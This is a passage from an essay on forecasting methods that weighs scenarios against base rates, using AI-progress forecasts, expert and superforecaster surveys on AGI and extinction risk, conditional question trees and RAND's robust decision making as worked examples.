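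Extending a trend works only if the forecaster picks the right one, as Cotra's model of AI progress shows. According to Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, Cotra's forecasts of company spending and computing prices were close. But she assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes training about 4 times as efficient, and the second about 240 times. Her figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, where most of the easy gains had already been made.

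### Did the superforecasters rely on base rates?

The organizers let people reason however they liked, so the scores don't directly measure how well base rates work. The forecasters' explanations give some idea of how they made their forecasts. Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters most concerned about AI, who found that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Skeptics also brought up technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than people predicted.

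Both arguments are informal versions of the outside view. The first treats the excitement of 2022 as another AI boom, and the second treats AI as another overhyped technology. But there had been only a few AI booms, and someone who examined the systems could have seen that they were improving in a way earlier systems had not. McCluskey says he couldn't get the skeptics to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. But he dealt with only a small part of the tournament and was describing people he had failed to persuade.

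On other subjects, the same forecasters used base rates well. Alexander estimates from centuries of records that a very deadly natural pandemic had about a 20 percent chance of occurring by 2100. The experts gave 8 percent and the superforecasters 4 percent, and he finds both figures reasonable given better medicine. He notes that the two groups tended to agree where clear past data existed and to disagree about things that had never happened.

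The problem in 2022 was therefore probably the use of old AI booms as a reference class, more than the use of base rates. Davidson's semi-informative priors, which also use base rates, gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036. In the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 percent. The dates and definitions differ, but Davidson's estimate shows that forecasters could use base rates carefully without dismissing the possibility of AGI.

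### What forecasters expect in 2026

Since then, forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 percent. Respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

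The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, and published results from April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050.

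The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 it was later. The gap is too small to mean much, but the superforecasters no longer stand out as the more skeptical group. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. That judgment is about the next few years, and 2050 could still be a good forecast if later progress is slow.

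### How fast do people adopt it?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument from precedent, which is that people will adopt AI gradually, over decades, as they did electricity and the internet. They call such technologies transformative, using the word more loosely than definitions that require a change comparable to the farming or industrial revolutions.

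They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, deciding to use those products, and changing how people work to benefit from them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

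This is a better use of past cases than a comparison with failed prophecies, because Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the cases turned out alike. But there are few such cases, and AI differs from them in some ways. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, while factories had to install wiring to use electric motors. An AI that could do the work of consultants and engineers might also help reorganize the firms that adopt it, which an electric motor could not. If so, the old adoption rates would no longer apply, which is again the problem of structural change.

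The data from 2026 support both views in part. According to figures cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in under five years. These figures count any use, however slight. The revenue figures show that spending has grown much faster, and on this measure AI 2027 was close to correct or even too cautious.

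The benefits have been slower to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The other work needed to turn code into software that people want limited the gains.

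Kokotajlo's 2021 story was roughly right that chatbots would become widespread by 2026 without a surge in economic growth. He told Collier that he had underestimated how many people would use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers the next several decades, so 18 months of data can't confirm it.

The two sides also agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague published an article with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can do, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Slow adoption today is therefore only weak evidence against AI 2027, and rapid progress on tests is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI speeding up AI research by a large factor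 would be clearer evidence for AI 2027, and its failure to do so after taking over most of the programming would be clearer evidence against it.

### Catastrophe

The tournament's participants disagreed most about disasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave catastrophe a 20 percent chance by 2100 and extinction a 6 percent chance. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3 percent for experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters.

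Months of argument changed few minds. When the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose only to 1 percent. They doubted both that AGI would arrive soon and that it would kill everyone, so their mistakes in forecasting AI's results on mathematics tests bear on only part of the disagreement.

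The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions over three years and their opinions about any of the long-term risks. So the accuracy scores also give little reason to favor one view of those risks over another.

The probabilities may depend on how the question was worded. A reader of the announcement points out that when the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to wording, since most had considered the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. The experts may also not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to such risks, compared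 with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasts of extinction from AI were better. Someone who gave extinction from AI a 3 percent chance gave survival a 97 percent chance, and someone who gave it 0.4 percent gave survival 99.6 percent. Survival would therefore favor the lower estimate by 99.6 to 97, or about 1.03 to 1.

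The next large group of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view the long-term risks differently from people who forecast badly.

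## How can scenarios and base rates be combined?

Forecasters often mix scenarios and base rates without meaning to. Kokotajlo based his AI scenarios on measured trends, and anyone who picks a reference class has to think about causes. Forecasters can also combine the two deliberately by adjusting a base rate for evidence about the specific case, weighting several scenarios, drawing short-term forecasting questions from scenarios, or using scenarios to test a plan.

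### Adjusting a base rate

In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams starts with a historical series as his baseline, then adjusts it for whatever is driving the numbers now, such as the official climate outlook or recent air traffic.

The hard part is deciding how far to move from the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula sets the distance by how predictable such cases are, but a forecaster with good records can count past cases instead. Suppose 100 companies have tried to build a new kind of power plant, and 10 succeeded. Eight of those 10 had an order from a utility by their fifth year, as did 30 of the 90 that failed. Of the 38 companies with an order by then, 8 succeeded, so such an order justifies raising the forecast for a new company from 10 percent to only 21 percent.

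Without such records, she can still work out an upper limit:

P(E given the evidence) ≤ P(E) / P(the evidence)

The more she expected a piece of news, the less it can raise her forecast. If she thought beforehand that the company had a 50 percent chance of getting an order, the order can at most double her forecast, from 10 percent to 20.

People easily forget base rates when news arrives. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a question on INFER, a forecasting platform used by the US government, about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. Early that year, forecasters noticed that the ruling junta had posted new election rules, and they collectively overcorrected. Myanmar held no national election that year.

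The best evidence for adjusting base rates comes from forecasting tournaments. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock write in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that the best forecasters looked up how often similar events had happened, adjusted for what was unusual about the case, and kept updating their forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock report that these forecasters scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information. Selection, training and teamwork also contributed to that lead.

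Critics object that adjustments can bring back the bias that the base rate removed, as they did when Edinburgh's tram planners cut their allowance for risk. A forecaster can guard against this by checking that her adjustments go both ways. Only 2 of the 62 companies without an order succeeded, so if she goes up to 21 percent for a company with an order, she should go down to 3 percent for a company without one. If she raises her forecast for every company she examines, she is claiming that they are all better than average. She can also record the base rate alongside her final forecast and later score both. People who adjusted did well in the tournaments, which largely answers the objection for short-term questions. For large projects and distant technologies, too few adjustments have been scored to tell whether they help.

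### Weighting several scenarios

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a set of scenarios. She defines them so that exactly one will happen, adds a remainder for "none of these", and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100 percent. She then estimates how likely the event is in each scenario, multiplies by the weight, and adds the results:

P(E) = Σ P(S) × P(E given S)

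Suppose an electricity company wants to know the chance that fusion will be cheaper than gas by 2050.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of cheap fusion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments fund a crash program | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
| Private companies make steady progress | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Solar power and batteries take the market | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| None of these | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
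| Total | 100% | | 15.1% |

The company knows little about the remainder, so it uses the base rate there, assuming that 10 percent of comparable technologies became cheaper than their rivals in a similar time. The total depends quite a lot on this guess, ranging from 13.1 percent if cheap fusion were impossible in the remainder to 33.1 percent if it were certain. The remainder's weight of 20 percent may also be too low, because the unpacking effect makes described futures seem more likely.

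The total is about five points above the base rate, and the company has to justify the difference. Most of it comes from the crash program. If that scenario had a weight of 5 percent and the other 10 points went to steady progress, the total would be 10.1 percent. So the company needs a reason to think a crash program has a 15 percent chance rather than 5 percent.

Arguing that a crash program would help isn't enough, because some technologies in the reference class had one too, and the base rate already includes their success. If one in 20 technologies in the class had a crash program, the company needs evidence that fusion is about three times as likely to get one, such as governments having already approved the funding. It could instead defend some other difference between fusion and the class. To raise the forecast from 10 to 15.1 percent, the company needs evidence that is about 1.6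 times as likely if cheap fusion is coming as if it isn't. This evidence doesn't have to be strong, but it has to be more than a well-written story about a crash program.

The obvious objection is that the company invented the weights. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, partly answers this by suggesting that a reader can put her own probabilities into someone else's breakdown. Someone who gives a crash program a 5 percent chance can then see that this is why her answer differs from the company's. But two people can find the source of their disagreement without either having a good estimate. To check the weights, forecasters would need many sets of scenarios, so that they could see whether those given a 15 percent weight happened about 15 percent of the time. Nobody has such a record for transformative technologies, so the company's weights can't be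 checked this way.

### Questions that show which story is unfolding

Scoblic and Tetlock propose a way to learn which scenario is coming true without waiting decades. They would break each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions and have skilled forecasters put probabilities on the answers. They propose this because they think scenarios give too broad a view of the future to act on, while a single forecast gives too narrow a view.

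Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China's economy grow by more than 10 percent in 2023?" passes, but "Will China threaten American interests?" does not. The question about growth belonged to a cluster for "Triumphant China", one of four scenarios for 2050 in a RAND report. Two other questions in the cluster were whether, at the end of 2020, China would control the island of Itu Aba, which Taiwan holds, and when China's global television network would draw a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

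Planners have long watched for early signals, as the Defense Logistics Agency did, but forecasts can change before anything happens. If forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10 percent to 20, the US Navy has useful information right away. Scoblic and Tetlock also hope that precise questions will make it harder for people to see signs of whichever story they already believe.

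China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its official growth rate for 2023 was 5.2 percent. Neither outcome is strong evidence about 2050. Suppose an analyst gave Triumphant China a 20 percent chance, and thought that growth above 10 percent had a 5 percent chance in that scenario and a 1 percent chance in any other. Growth above 10 percent would have raised her estimate for Triumphant China to 56 percent, but the far more likely outcome, slower growth, lowers it only to 19.3 percent.

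A less dramatic question can be more useful. If growth above 5 percent had a 70 percent chance in a world heading for triumph and a 40 percent chance otherwise, a "yes" would raise her estimate of triumph to 30 percent and a "no" would lower it to 11. Three such questions, all answered "yes", would raise it to 57 percent if they were independent. If all three answers reflected the same economic recovery, her estimate should stay closer to 30, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse.

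The article reports no trial of question clusters. More recently, Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman developed the idea into a full procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Analysts write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and signals, and turn the signals into questions. They keep the most informative questions, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and reconsider a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions. The paper's summary describes the approach as exploratory and gives no results. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* also explains how analysts could fit forecasting into scenario planning and other techniques they already use.

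### Conditional trees

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tested one part of this process, finding questions worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person gave a probability, then named events along the way that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. A separate team turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

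Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to shorten the list. They then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much each answer would be expected to change a person's mind. Let p be her current probability of extinction and q her probability after learning an answer. The size of the change is

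D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The question's value is the average of D over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Dividing this value by the maximum value of any question, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent. The forecaster saw a 0.5 percent chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10 percent if that happened. The formula gives this question 25 percent of the maximum value, which is very high for such an unlikely event, because cases in which it happens account for half of the forecaster's original extinction estimate.

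The superforecasters' average for this question was 3.55 percent, the highest of any question due by 2030. The best of the ten popular AI questions that the researchers took from forecasting platforms scored 0.28 percent. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily have arisen by chance (p = .10).

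This comparison favors the new method because the researchers picked most of their own questions for doing well in the quick round, but picked the platforms' questions for popularity. A few strong opinions also had a large effect. One person gave the question about AI shutting people out a score of 25 percent, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. The study is decent evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than choosing by popularity, but the "nine times" figure is shaky.

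It also gives some support to the objection that early indicators may be weak evidence of later outcomes. The experts thought questions due by 2030 would remove an average of 0.63 percent of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9 percent for questions due between 2050 and 2070. The superforecasters' top question overall was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would fail to respond effectively. The answer would be informative, but a government would want warning well before such an event.

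The two groups also disagreed about what to watch. The experts' top question was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI that reliably does what people intend. That question scored 14.7 percent with the experts and 0.37 percent with the superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a related 22-person project on why such groups disagree. In both projects, people who worried less about AI tended to want evidence of concrete harm, while those who worried more also looked at what AI could do and whether developers could control it.

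The study also had seven superforecasters weight 16 scenarios, which covered every combination of four events happening or not. The researchers made sure that each person's weights added up to 100 percent and showed them the extinction risk that their answers implied. The average was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent in the main survey several months earlier. Most of the gap came from two people who had raised their estimates, one from 0.1 percent to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 percent to 4.2 percent. The researchers couldn't tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had changed their minds. Tetlock's experience with Canada makes the second possibility a concern, because vivid scenarios can raise the estimates within them even when the weights add up to 100 percent.

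Participants in the study were guessing how they would react to future events. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as much as they expected. Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the indicators to the public in August 2024, so a larger group can now forecast them. Nobody has yet shown that forecasters can use the answers to early questions to tell which long-range scenario is coming true.

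### Testing a plan across many futures

Planners can also use scenarios without deciding which is most likely. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) argues that seeking predictions can do harm in a fast-changing world, and describes how to use computers to improve decisions rather than forecasts.

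RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the process in four steps. Planners first set out their goals, their options and what they don't know. They then run a computer model of each option under thousands to millions of combinations of assumptions. Next, they search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) calls this step scenario discovery, because each cluster of failures becomes a scenario. Finally, the planners compare the trade-offs and either choose a plan or go back to improve one.

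This method uses the plan's weaknesses to choose the scenarios, whereas writers usually choose the scenarios first and then test the plan. Suppose the electricity company simulates its large gas-fired station in 10,000 futures and loses money in 4,000 of them, nearly all with cheap fusion before 2050. Cheap fusion before 2050 is then the one scenario it needs to worry about. The result doesn't mean the company has a 40 percent chance of losing money, because the share of failures depends on the range of assumptions it decided to try.

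The company can now ask how likely that scenario would have to be to change its decision. If the large station earns $300 million without early fusion and loses $500 million with it, while several small units earn $100 million either way, the large station has the better average as long as

300 × (1 − p) − 500 × p > 100

which means that p is below 25 percent. The base rate of 10 percent and the weighted forecast of 15.1 percent are both below that, so the company doesn't need to settle which is right. It may still prefer the small units if it couldn't survive a loss of $500 million.

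Planners have used the method on real decisions. Lempert describes a stress test of the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which aimed to make travel easier and fairer while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) apply it to water planning, where past rainfall and river flows have become a less reliable guide to future conditions. Recent work mostly argues for wider use. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts to work through many models with the public and decision-makers instead of offering a single answer.

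There is some experimental evidence that scenarios change people's choices. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, and seems to have paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether they chose better depends on how likely the worst cases were, since a plan that guards against the worst cases usually gives up some benefit in ordinary years.

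Robust decision making postpones the problem of invented weights until the final comparison, but it needs a model that includes the futures that matter. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes using the method for AI policy by generating thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that work in almost all of them. Engineers understand reservoirs and road networks well enough to simulate them, but nobody has a tested model of how governments and companies would respond to much more capable AI. Running a poor model thousands of times doesn't correct its errors, as energy modelers found with the cost of solar power.
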